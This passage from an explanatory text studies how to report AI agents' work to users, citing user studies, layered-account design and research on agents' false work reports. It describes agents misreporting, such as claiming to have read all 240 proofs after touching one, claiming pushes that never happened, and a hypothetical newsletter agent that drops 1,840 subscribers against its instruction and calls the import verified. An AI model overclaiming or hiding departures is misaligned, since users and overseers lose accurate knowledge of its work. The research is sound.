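Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals. Suh and colleagues ran the agent on each goal, for an average of 84 minutes. Each participant then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in the comparison interface, and half used Atlas first. They had 20 minutes per run to trace its course, find a decision they would have made differently, connect its outputs to the goal and choose a next step. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires.

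In both interfaces, participants had the full transcript and all the outputs of the run they were reviewing, and could ask the agent questions. The transcript in the comparison interface also included the directions that the agent had pursued, deferred and ruled out. Providing this information in both interfaces is a strength of the design. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026) reports that comparisons of interactive and static explanations often give the two groups unequal information. Any advantage could then come from the extra information rather than from the interface.

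Participants rated decision transparency, or how well they felt they could tell what the agent had chosen, why, and what it had passed over. The median rating was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the comparison interface, and all 14 participants preferred Atlas for this purpose. For making sense of the outputs, the medians were 6.0 and 4.0. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20 where lower is better, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. Ratings for connecting the work to the research goal improved less, and five participants rated the two interfaces equally on this measure.

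Eight participants used the deferred and ruled-out branches as a list of things to try next. One noticed that the agent had tested only two of the four or five hypotheses it proposed, and decided to test two of the others.

Three participants found it easier to keep track of where they were in the comparison interface, because the extra structure in Atlas gave them more places to get lost. Two of them thought this was because they were still learning Atlas, and all three had rated it at least as high as the comparison interface for orientation in the questionnaires after each session. However, a user who opens an account once a week may never get past the learning stage, so a layered account should work for somebody who has forgotten how it is organised.

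The small number of participants is not the only limit on these results. Each person reviewed two different runs, and those in the comparison interface happened to be larger, averaging 190 outputs against 151, mostly because they had more papers. The extra material could have made that interface seem more tiring. The questions on decision transparency also asked about directions the agent had considered but not pursued, which Atlas shows on screen as branches.

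More importantly, the study collected ratings but did not test whether participants who felt they understood the agent's decisions had understood them correctly, or whether Atlas helped them catch a bad one. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this. A neat tree that left out a wrong sample limit might have received the same ratings.

One encouraging case comes from a later trial, in which six of the participants used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the dataset it was supposed to use.

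### What has to be in the top layer

During the same week, most of the six stayed in the chat and did not discover the different views of the outputs on their own, even though they had volunteered to use Atlas and had been given a tutorial. A busy newsletter owner seems even less likely to explore.

If 30 percent of the readers of each layer opened the next one, then of 1,000 people who read about the outcome, 300 would open the decisions, 90 the evidence, and 27 the step log.

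The 30 percent is an assumption for illustration. Someone who opens one layer is probably more likely than average to open another. But even if half the readers continued each time, only one in eight would reach the log, so most would miss any important fact that appears only there. People also tend to look further when something seems wrong, so if something has gone wrong and the top layer makes everything seem fine, fewer of them would open the next layer.

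Designers therefore need a promotion rule, meaning a rule for what must appear in the top layer wherever in the run it happened. It should cover:

- irreversible acts;
- departures from the instruction;
- unfinished work;
- spending;
- contact with outsiders.

A user can't undo an irreversible act but may be able to limit the damage if they hear of it soon enough. If the agent departed from the instruction, the user has something other than what they asked for. Unfinished work becomes the user's job, often with a deadline. Spending can continue after the run, as with a subscription that renews every month. When the agent contacts outsiders, it can't take an email back, and the recipient may answer before the user has read the account.

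The earlier importance ranking is still useful for ordering items within the top layer, but it can't replace the rule. If the agent sent one badly worded email and made six larger decisions, a list of the top five might leave out the email.

Software can apply part of the rule by searching the log for deletions, payments and outgoing messages, without relying on the agent's judgment. Departures from instructions and unfinished work are harder to detect because someone has to compare the result with the instruction, and the monitors described earlier missed many decisions of this kind. An agent that departed from an instruction is also a poor judge of whether the departure matters. It is better to promote doubtful items, since an unnecessary line takes a few seconds to read.

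Grouping similar actions mostly prevents the top layer from filling up. An agent might delete 40 files or write to 300 suppliers, and listing each action separately would make the top layer as useless as the log. "Emailed 300 suppliers as you asked; 4 messages bounced" takes one line and separates the exception from the expected result. The rule can also ignore temporary files that the agent created and then deleted, because nobody else relied on them.

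Reporting empty categories also helps. If the account doesn't mention spending, the user can't tell whether the agent spent nothing or nobody looked. Stating that the agent made no payments settles the question and gives the user a claim to check.

The rule will miss some important decisions. If the instruction for an experiment gave no sample size, an agent's decision to limit the sample to 20 would fit none of the five categories but could still ruin the result. The highest-ranked decisions therefore belong at the top as well, even when they fit no category.

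### The newsletter run in four layers

Under the promotion rule, all four decisions from the newsletter run reach the top. The agent departed from the instruction when it left out 1,840 people, and the missing regions and the skipped test are both unfinished work. Keeping the old account open may mean another month's fee. The outcome layer could read:

> The move isn't finished. The new provider has 11,160 of your 13,000 subscribers, but not the other 1,840. You asked the agent to move your subscribers, but it left out everyone with no recorded open in the past 12 months, so you'll want to decide what to do about them before the next issue. If you send regional editions, you'll also want to restore the regions by then, because the agent dropped them after two failed imports. The agent didn't send a test message, so you'll want to send one before the next issue to find out whether sending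 works. I suggest keeping the old account open until all this is done, even if it costs another month's fee, because it still has the missing addresses and regions. The agent deleted nothing, made no payments and sent no messages.

Each item links to a passage in the decision layer. The one on the region column could be the better version from earlier. For the excluded subscribers, suppose that the agent left a decision record at step 57. The passage could then read:

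> The agent left out 1,840 subscribers (carried out, not yet approved)
>
> You asked the agent to move your subscribers. While cleaning the list, it decided to leave out anyone with no recorded open in the past 12 months, which removed 1,840 of 13,000 people (steps 58 and 59). It had also considered importing everyone, or importing these people under a separate label and not mailing them (step 57). Its recorded reason was that mail to dormant addresses can push later issues into spam folders. This doesn't explain why it rejected the separate label, since people under that label wouldn't have been mailed. The agent also assumed that recorded opens show who reads the newsletter, but your old provider can't count every open. The people left out won't get the next issue unless you add them. Their addresses are still in the old account.

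The evidence layer for this decision contains:

- the agent's decision record (step 57);
- the line of the script that applies the 12-month rule (step 58);
- the row counts, 13,000 in and 11,160 out (step 59);
- the 1,840 addresses, each with the date of its last recorded open, if there is one;
- the agent's final comparison, with a note that it used the file from which the 1,840 were already missing.

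The last item is there because the agent used that comparison in its own report to call the import verified. An owner who has seen both documents will want to know why they conflict.

The step log has all 212 entries. Step 59 has a link up to the passage about the excluded subscribers, and the 12 export steps are labeled "routine export".

Suppose the owner reads only the outcome layer, decides that inactive readers don't matter, and sends the next issue. A week later someone writes to ask why it never came. The owner searches for the person's address, finds it among the 1,840, and follows the link up to the rule that excluded it. If this person has been reading every issue, the assumption behind the rule was wrong in at least one case, and the owner has good reason to restore the others before closing the old account.

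## How much to show: information overload and missed errors

The sentence explaining that the old provider can't count every open was one layer further down, and the newsletter's owner sent the next issue without reading it. Moving that sentence to the top would have helped here, but a designer can't know in advance which detail an owner will need, and a top layer with every detail would duplicate the log.

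Errors in delegated work often sit in details, such as a 12-month cut-off or a sample limit of 20. Few people read an account that gives every detail. People do read summaries, but these leave out details, including the ones that would reveal an error. The final reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied mentioned only about one action in eleven. Reporting every action wouldn't solve the problem either, because of information overload, in which more detail makes a reader understand less or miss more.

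### What people read and skip

Most of the evidence on how people read agents' work comes from software developers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 140 of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

Many agents also display their reasoning, and people often skip it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the relevant question, 42 percent said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing. Yet 58 percent of the same respondents wanted a lasting record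 or audit log of the agent's activity. These answers are compatible, since people can want a record to consult without intending to read it all.

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention to the task and the agent's plan. Once the agent started working and text filled the screen, two of them looked away, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, nobody could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarise the first one. Asking for the number of functions is a harsh test, because someone who wants a spreadsheet has little reason to remember it. But this was a single small task, and all four engineers were present while the agent worked.

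Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and identified four shortcuts that people use to review finished work without reading all of it. A reviewer using any of the four would have let the newsletter run pass.

| Shortcut | What the newsletter's owner would have found |
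|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | A plan to move the subscribers, with no sign of the dropped column |
| Treat passing tests as proof | A comparison that passed, against a file that already lacked 1,840 people |
| Skim the output and the agent's summary | A tidy list of 11,160 addresses and the word "verified" |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A reasonable-sounding point about dormant addresses and spam folders |

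Reading the plan is particularly risky when the agent has departed from it. As described earlier, final reports in these cases tend to reflect the plan more than what the agent did, so a user who compares the report with the plan may find that they agree and conclude that all went well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time, not as laziness. One participant did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on that person to know how the code worked. But a design that requires this of everyone will fail with most users, so it makes more sense to plan for users who skim.

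### Three studies of finding an agent's errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how the display of an agent's work affects people's ability to find its errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses websites for a user and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

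The opening study used this display as it was. Participants ran several tasks at once, and the researchers checked the results.

- Adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. The participant had also asked for two side dishes. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.
- Listing a recipe site's tuna appetizers went wrong in five of ten attempts, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the examples in the appetizer section.
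- Working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of these attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment, which a user who is away can't do. Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something.

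For the next study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants imagined that they were returning to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was right. The full record was still available beside each display.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, in which names and actions linked to screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions that had affected the answer. For the aquarium, one assumption was that the family wanted no guest passes. This design largely left out the order of events.

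| Design | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart did worst in the most important case, when the agent's answer was wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done the same. An agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still misread one of them, and a chart of the order won't show the misreading. But participants also struggled when they weren't shown the process. Some found the specification disconnected from what had happened, and participants opened the full record more often with it than with the other designs, which may partly explain the extra time they took.

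These percentages may not be comparable because each design had its own tasks, some of which may have been easier. The gap between 39 and 65 percent is also only about six judgments out of 23.

The last study combined the specification with the agent's full record. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if it was unclear. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with a copy of the original.

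| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages relative to how widely individual results vary:

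g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and the original display, and s is the typical standard deviation of the results. J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. When participants caught a wrong answer, the new display saved them about 41 seconds, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing gives 0.67, which J reduces to 0.65, and the minus sign means that the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

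With the new display, participants caught errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the original display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers.

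A likely reason for the misplaced confidence is that the ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Better navigation can't fix either problem.

### What 12 participants can show

The confidence intervals are wide. The one for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study found no clear difference in accuracy between the displays but didn't rule one out. The interval for time saved also includes zero. In the table, only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so by 0.01. That result is based on 11 missed errors with each display, some of which may have come from the same person.

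The setting may also have hidden a benefit, because participants could use a web browser and many redid the task themselves, which works equally well with any display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

Small studies are better at revealing a problem than at measuring it. If half of users would miss a certain error, a group of 12 will almost certainly include someone who does. If only one user in ten would miss it, the chance that nobody in the group does is 28 percent (0.9^12). The missed errors in the aquarium prices are therefore good evidence that people overlook an agent's assumptions, whereas an effect size of 0.85 is a reason to run a larger study. It is also a reason not to accept an account just because its readers feel well informed.

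### Replay or a list of changes

Twenty years earlier, researchers on military displays had studied the similar problem of how to inform someone who has looked away from a changing situation. One obvious answer is to replay what the person missed. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) tested replay with 35 people who watched a simulated airspace of about 50 aircraft. Participants had to report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft turning toward their ship. From time to time the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

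Each participant had one of five displays:

- the current map, with no further help;
- the map with a button that replayed the missed period at 20 times normal speed;
- the same replay, with red triangles on aircraft as they changed;
- the map with red triangles that stayed until the participant reported the change, and no replay;
- the map with a table in which the software listed the time of each change, the aircraft and what had changed.

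People with the table missed nothing, made the fewest errors and responded 57 percent faster than people with the map alone. After an interruption, people with the table took about 10 seconds to report each change. People with the plain replay took 32 seconds, longer than the 23 seconds people took with no help, and reported only half of the changes. They still used the replay more than 30 times in each 15-minute session.

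People who saw the triangles that stayed on the map missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because they knew which aircraft had changed but had to guess how. An account that marks step 59 as "important" without mentioning the 1,840 people would likewise leave its reader to guess what was important about it.

Even people who are watching miss changes. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that people without aids missed 30 percent of the significant changes that happened while they were watching and up to 48 percent of those that happened during interruptions.

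Scrolling through an agent's transcript is a kind of replay, so the study's result is evidence against making it the main way to catch up. Even at 20 times normal speed, a six-hour run would take 18 minutes to watch. A list of changes suits a returning user better, although the study covered interruptions of seconds or minutes, and only seven people used each display.

A list of changes helped people find more in the airspace task, but showing requirements and assumptions did not help people find more errors in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The most important difference is probably where the entries came from. The airspace software detected changes accurately using fixed rules, while the ticks in the other study were based on the agent's own claims. The airspace task also defined a significant change beforehand, and participants only had to report it. People judging an agent's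 answer had to decide whether it was right, and they could read an assumption without realising that it was wrong.

Later work on interruptions had less clear-cut results. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* describes a recovery aid for teams that control unmanned aircraft. People took longer to recover with it but made more accurate decisions, especially in complex situations. That would often be a good trade for a returning user. For the newsletter's owner, spending another minute is better than making a wrong decision that affects 1,840 readers.

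### Completeness and soundness

Deciding how much to show involves both how much of an explanation is true (its soundness) and how much of the relevant information it covers (its completeness). "The new provider accepted 11,160 rows" is sound but incomplete. "All subscribers have been moved" is unsound, and adding detail would not make it true.

In a 2013 study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Todd Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the soundness and completeness of explanations for a program that recommended music. More complete explanations helped people understand how the program worked, and completeness mattered more than soundness. When oversimplification made explanations very unsound, people found them more mentally demanding and lost trust in them.

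*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how a simple model calculated its prices were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in.

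Kulesza and colleagues favour showing more and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn against it, but they measured different things. Kulesza's team mainly tested whether people understood a system they would go on using and adjusting. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team also tested whether people caught a bad result, which is closer to what a returning user has to do. Someone can understand how a 12-month filter works and still not notice that it removed a loyal reader.

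The added information also differed. A formula is the same for every apartment and doesn't draw attention to the strange one. An account of a run can be complete in a narrower sense if it covers every exception and unmet requirement but not every step, which adds much less to read.

### Deciding what to keep

An account should be organised by what the user asked for and what the agent assumed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that 63 percent of survey respondents reviewed an agent's code by comparing the output with the requirements, making this the most common method. It also suits the returning user, who knows the requirements but not the order of events. The newsletter's owner presumably wanted to move every subscriber to the new provider, keep their data, and be able to send the next issue from there. The agent didn't meet the first two requirements. Nobody has sent a message,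 so it is unknown whether the agent met the third, and the account should mark it with a question mark instead of a tick.

The overview should tick a requirement only if something other than the agent's statement supports it. It should show each assumption with its consequence, because "opens indicate reading" is easy to accept until the user reads "so 1,840 people won't get your newsletter". Two participants in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worried that an overview with few or no assumptions had missed something. They were right to worry, since an agent can hardly finish a long run without making assumptions.

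When an account is too long, the agent should cut repetition before it cuts exceptions. Shortening every part by half would be a mistake, because routine work fills most of the lines and an exception may have only one. Grouping similar actions, such as the 300 emails to suppliers, removes much of the repetition, and the agent can also cut repeated mentions of the same check.

The length should depend on the stakes, not on how long the agent worked. A line is worth including if

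p × c > r

where p is the chance that the line leads the user to prevent a problem, c is the cost of that problem and r is the cost of reading the line. Suppose that there is a 1 in 50 chance that mentioning the skipped test prevents a fault that would take three hours to fix. The line then saves 216 seconds on average and takes perhaps five to read. A line about removing stray spaces saves almost nothing. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, and r grows with the length of the account, because each extra line makes it likelier that the reader gives up before an important one. The calculation is still useful for comparing lines.

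In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents said they oversee an agent more closely when the task is important or risky. They can only do this if they know where the risk is, so the agent's account has to state the stakes early and in the user's terms.

Some designers instead try to make people think harder. Catalan and colleagues recommend interfaces that interrupt the user and require some analysis before the work continues. That may be worthwhile before closing the old mail account, but a user who has to answer questions about every routine run will probably learn to click through them.

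### Forty lines cut to six

If the newsletter agent had written a 40-line summary instead of its single sentence, each line would belong there only if it changed what the owner did next.

| Subject | Lines before | Lines after | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting and tidying the list | 11 | 0 | It worked, and the owner has nothing to do |
| Import attempts | 9 | 1 | The failures matter here only because the regions are missing |
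| Comparing the import with the uploaded file | 7 | 0 | The check couldn't have found the missing people |
| Working notes and temporary files | 6 | 0 | Nobody else relies on them |
| Features of the new provider | 5 | 0 | The owner has already chosen it |
| Inactive addresses | 1 | 2 | The owner needs the number and the assumption behind it |
| The old account | 1 | 1 | Closing it too early could lose data |
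| The test message | 0 | 1 | The agent didn't mention that it had skipped the test |
| Deletions, payments and messages | 0 | 1 | The owner would otherwise have to look |

Three of the six remaining lines contain something the original lacked. Shortening a summary can't restore what its writer left out, so whoever cuts it has to work from the list of decisions and the log as well. The result could be:

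> The new provider is missing 1,840 of your 13,000 subscribers, and you'll need to decide before the next issue whether to add them. The agent left them out because they had no recorded open in 12 months, but your old provider can't count every open, so some of them may be regular readers. It's best to keep the old account open for now because it has the missing addresses and regions. The imported subscribers have no region, so if you send regional editions, you'll need to restore the regions first. Nobody has sent a message through the new provider, so you should send yourself a test before the next issue. The agent deleted nothing, made no payments and sent no messages.

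The lines are ordered so that someone who reads only the first three knows that the move is incomplete, why the missing people may matter, and what not to close. The sentence about uncounted opens has moved up from the decision layer because it could reverse the owner's choice.

Dropping the comparison was the closest call, but the first line already contradicts the agent's report, and the details are in the evidence layer.

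Since many owners will spot-check anyway, the account could include useful examples to check. Seeing ten of the 1,840 addresses, chosen from people who had recently replied to an issue, might help an owner find a flaw in the rule faster than reading a paragraph about how providers count opens. Ten chosen at random might show nothing. This suggestion would need testing.

If the list belonged to a clinic that sends appointment reminders, six lines would be too few. A patient left off the list could miss treatment, so the account should also give the date of the next reminder and name every omitted patient who has an appointment before then, even if that takes three pages.

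## Checking reported actions against the log

Cutting an account to six lines, or extending it to three pages, helps only if the lines are true. The newsletter agent's own report was a single sentence, and its first word was wrong. A report can mislead about actions through overclaim or omission. An overclaim is a statement that the agent did work which the step log shows it did not do. An omission leaves out something the agent did or failed to do. An account of actions is faithful if the step log supports it, so anyone with the log can test it without guessing what the agent intended. (Reasons need other evidence, since a log can show that an agent dropped a column but not why.)

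### Why the final report is weak evidence

The agent that did the work also writes the report, so it can repeat its mistakes there. If it mistook a filtered list for the full list, it will probably make the same mistake when it describes the result, and normally nothing makes it reread the log first.

Some false claims are based on real work. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich present, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote copy of the code, but the last command in the log only displayed their status. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) when it had only inspected a test run and read some files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich allow that the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described.

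Training may encourage agents to claim work they did not do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest that if the graders used in training reward a convincing summary without checking the work, a report that admits a gap can score lower than one that claims completeness. They also suggest that this could happen even if no grader is fooled. If the training tasks are so easy that the agent always does what it reports, training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when the work becomes tedious. They did not test either explanation.

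### How much reports leave out

To measure omission, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model split each final report into claims and then matched the claims to log entries. A claim that named a file or command went to the first entry with the same name. A claim such as "I did not modify the config" counted as supported if no entry touched that file. A language model decided most of the claims that these rules could not place, which were slightly more than half. The omission score is

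Om(L, R) = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R matches) / |L|

where L is the log, R is the report and |L| is the number of actions in the log. If a log has 50 actions and the claims match five of them, omission is 0.9.

Across 5,115 sessions, the average report omitted 90.6% of the actions in the log. A model that reconstructed the types of action in a log from the report alone scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

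The omission score is high mostly because reports are short. The formula matches each claim to at most one action, and a typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so even a perfectly accurate report of that length would score at least 0.93. The kinds of claim are more informative. About a third asserted an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed". Readers most need to check these claims, but a log of actions is least able to confirm them directly.

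The drift toward the plan, described earlier, is the more worrying result, and it hardly changed when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. Agents abandoned 28 percent of their planned steps on average, but developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan, so departing from the plan was not itself a sign of bad work. Still, a large gap between plan and log is a good reason to check the report closely.

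Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used the language model to check each claim it handled against the log. The model labeled 35.3 percent of the claims unsupported. They then compared its labels with hand coding on 99 claims.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the hand coder agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the hand coder rejected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the 35.3 percent. The omission score still holds, because a lenient model can only make reports look more complete than they are. Anyone who plans to use a model as a checker should run a similar comparison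 first, because a lenient checker adds to the false reassurance the user already gets from the agent's report.

### Claims to have read everything

Smyth and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by choosing a claim that software can check. Their OverclaimBench test asks an agent to review a set of files and report how it scoped the review. The five tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan drawn from 519 documents. The files fit within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models. The prompts applied no pressure and the tools worked. Twelve models did 20 runs per task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

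The software identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool used by the agent or one of its helper agents. Listing the file's name was not enough. A search that returned one unique line was enough, so an agent could count as having touched a file of several hundred lines after seeing only one of them.

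Even by this generous standard, the agent left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, it claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues count both kinds as misleading, for a total of 80.4 percent of incomplete reviews. That rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched a single proof and reported reading all 240 in full.

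The false claims hid missed defects. Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as an API that returned full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77 percent, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

A language model classified each incomplete review as misleading or not. Its task was easier than that of the checker that failed in the other study, because it received a list of the untouched files and only had to classify the report's wording. It judged each review eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 705 of 774 cases, which shows that it was consistent but not necessarily accurate.

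In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required half the agents to use helpers and barred the other half from using them. Requiring helpers cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 per 600 runs. This more thorough work reduced the total number of misleading reviews from about 276 to 183, but it didn't make agents more likely to disclose what they had left undone. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 81 to 94 percent.

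The rates probably overstate how common the problem is in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce overclaims, and they refined them mainly using Claude Opus.

Touching a file also doesn't mean the agent checked it. Of the runs that touched every file, 18 percent read less than half of the unique lines. In another trial, Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof to approve. In the reports that approved it, the model had restated the faulty step correctly without marking the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A user can confirm from a log that the model read the proof, but not that it examined it.

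### False claims in everyday reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, estimated how often reports from real work contain a false or unsupported claim. They took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen coding sessions and compared its claims with the record of the session up to that point. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. A claim was not unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't run a test. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

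To find out what goes wrong, the study used a separate collection of 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to a different repository from the one the pull request used |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
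| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one component as the cause of silent audio, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because some claims fit two categories. These figures cover errors that users noticed, so errors that are hard to notice may be distributed differently.

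Many of these claims appear alongside real work. In the "Done" example, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it sent them to the wrong place. A reader who checked only whether the tests had passed would have accepted the report.

Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. The time excludes the gaps in which the user was reading, thinking or typing, so it is a poor measure of the user's own effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in a sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction may have been about the failing software rather than the report.

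If the newsletter's owner believes the report and closes the old account, the 1,840 addresses may be impossible to recover, however many messages the owner sends the agent.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The three headline figures are shares of different things, so together they don't show that agents misreport between a third and nine tenths of their work.

| Study | Figure | Share of what | What counts |
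|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 90.6% (mean) | Actions in a session's log | No claim in the report refers to the action |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Incomplete file reviews | The report claims full coverage or doesn't mention the gap |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Work reports | At least one claim is false or goes beyond the record |

Even within a single study, the result depends on the denominator. The misleading reviews in OverclaimBench make up 80 percent of incomplete runs but 55 percent of all runs. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 percent of reports, but figures they published for 409 of those reports imply that about 21 percent of individual claims were unfaithful. A longer report is more likely to contain an unfaithful claim, so the percentage of reports with one depends partly on how long the reports are.

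Two of the studies, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, drew on SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded coding sessions, so their results are not independent. Smyth and colleagues instead built their tasks to expose a weakness. None of the studies covers anything like moving a mailing list, and none gives the probability that a particular report is false. Still, their findings agree well enough to justify checking reports routinely, not only when something looks wrong.

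### When an omission matters

A summary has to omit most of what happened. The passages written for the newsletter's owner about the excluded subscribers and the region column refer to eight of the 212 log entries, so by the formula above their omission score would be about 0.96. The agent's own sentence contains two claims, so it would score at least 0.99. These scores are close, even though only the agent's sentence conceals the missing people from the owner.

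An omission is a fault if the missing fact would change the user's judgement of the work. Knowing about the 131 reads would not affect whether the owner accepts the move, but knowing that the cleaning script removed 1,840 people would. The same test applies to work the agent didn't do, such as sending a test message.

This standard is less exact than a formula, because whoever writes the account has to predict what the user would care about. An agent might also defend almost any omission by saying it seemed unimportant. The instruction and the promotion rule, which lists what must always reach the top layer, limit that excuse. The account should include any departure from the instruction, even one the agent thought unimportant.

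Counting the actions a report mentions would be a poor substitute for checking them against the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the rate of omitted actions was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

An omission can also make a true statement misleading. In one OverclaimBench run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had looked inside only 136 of them, and most readers would assume it had looked inside them all. In a better report, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and identified the largest group it had not read. Both reports left out nearly all the detail, but only the second gave readers what they needed to decide how far to trust the review.

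A report can also be too cautious. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to say less. They describe a report that said an agent had added a tooltip in seven places, when one of them had only the supporting code. The corrected report should keep the six finished places and identify the unfinished one. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error, but the user wouldn't learn about the work that succeeded.

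### Checking a report claim by claim

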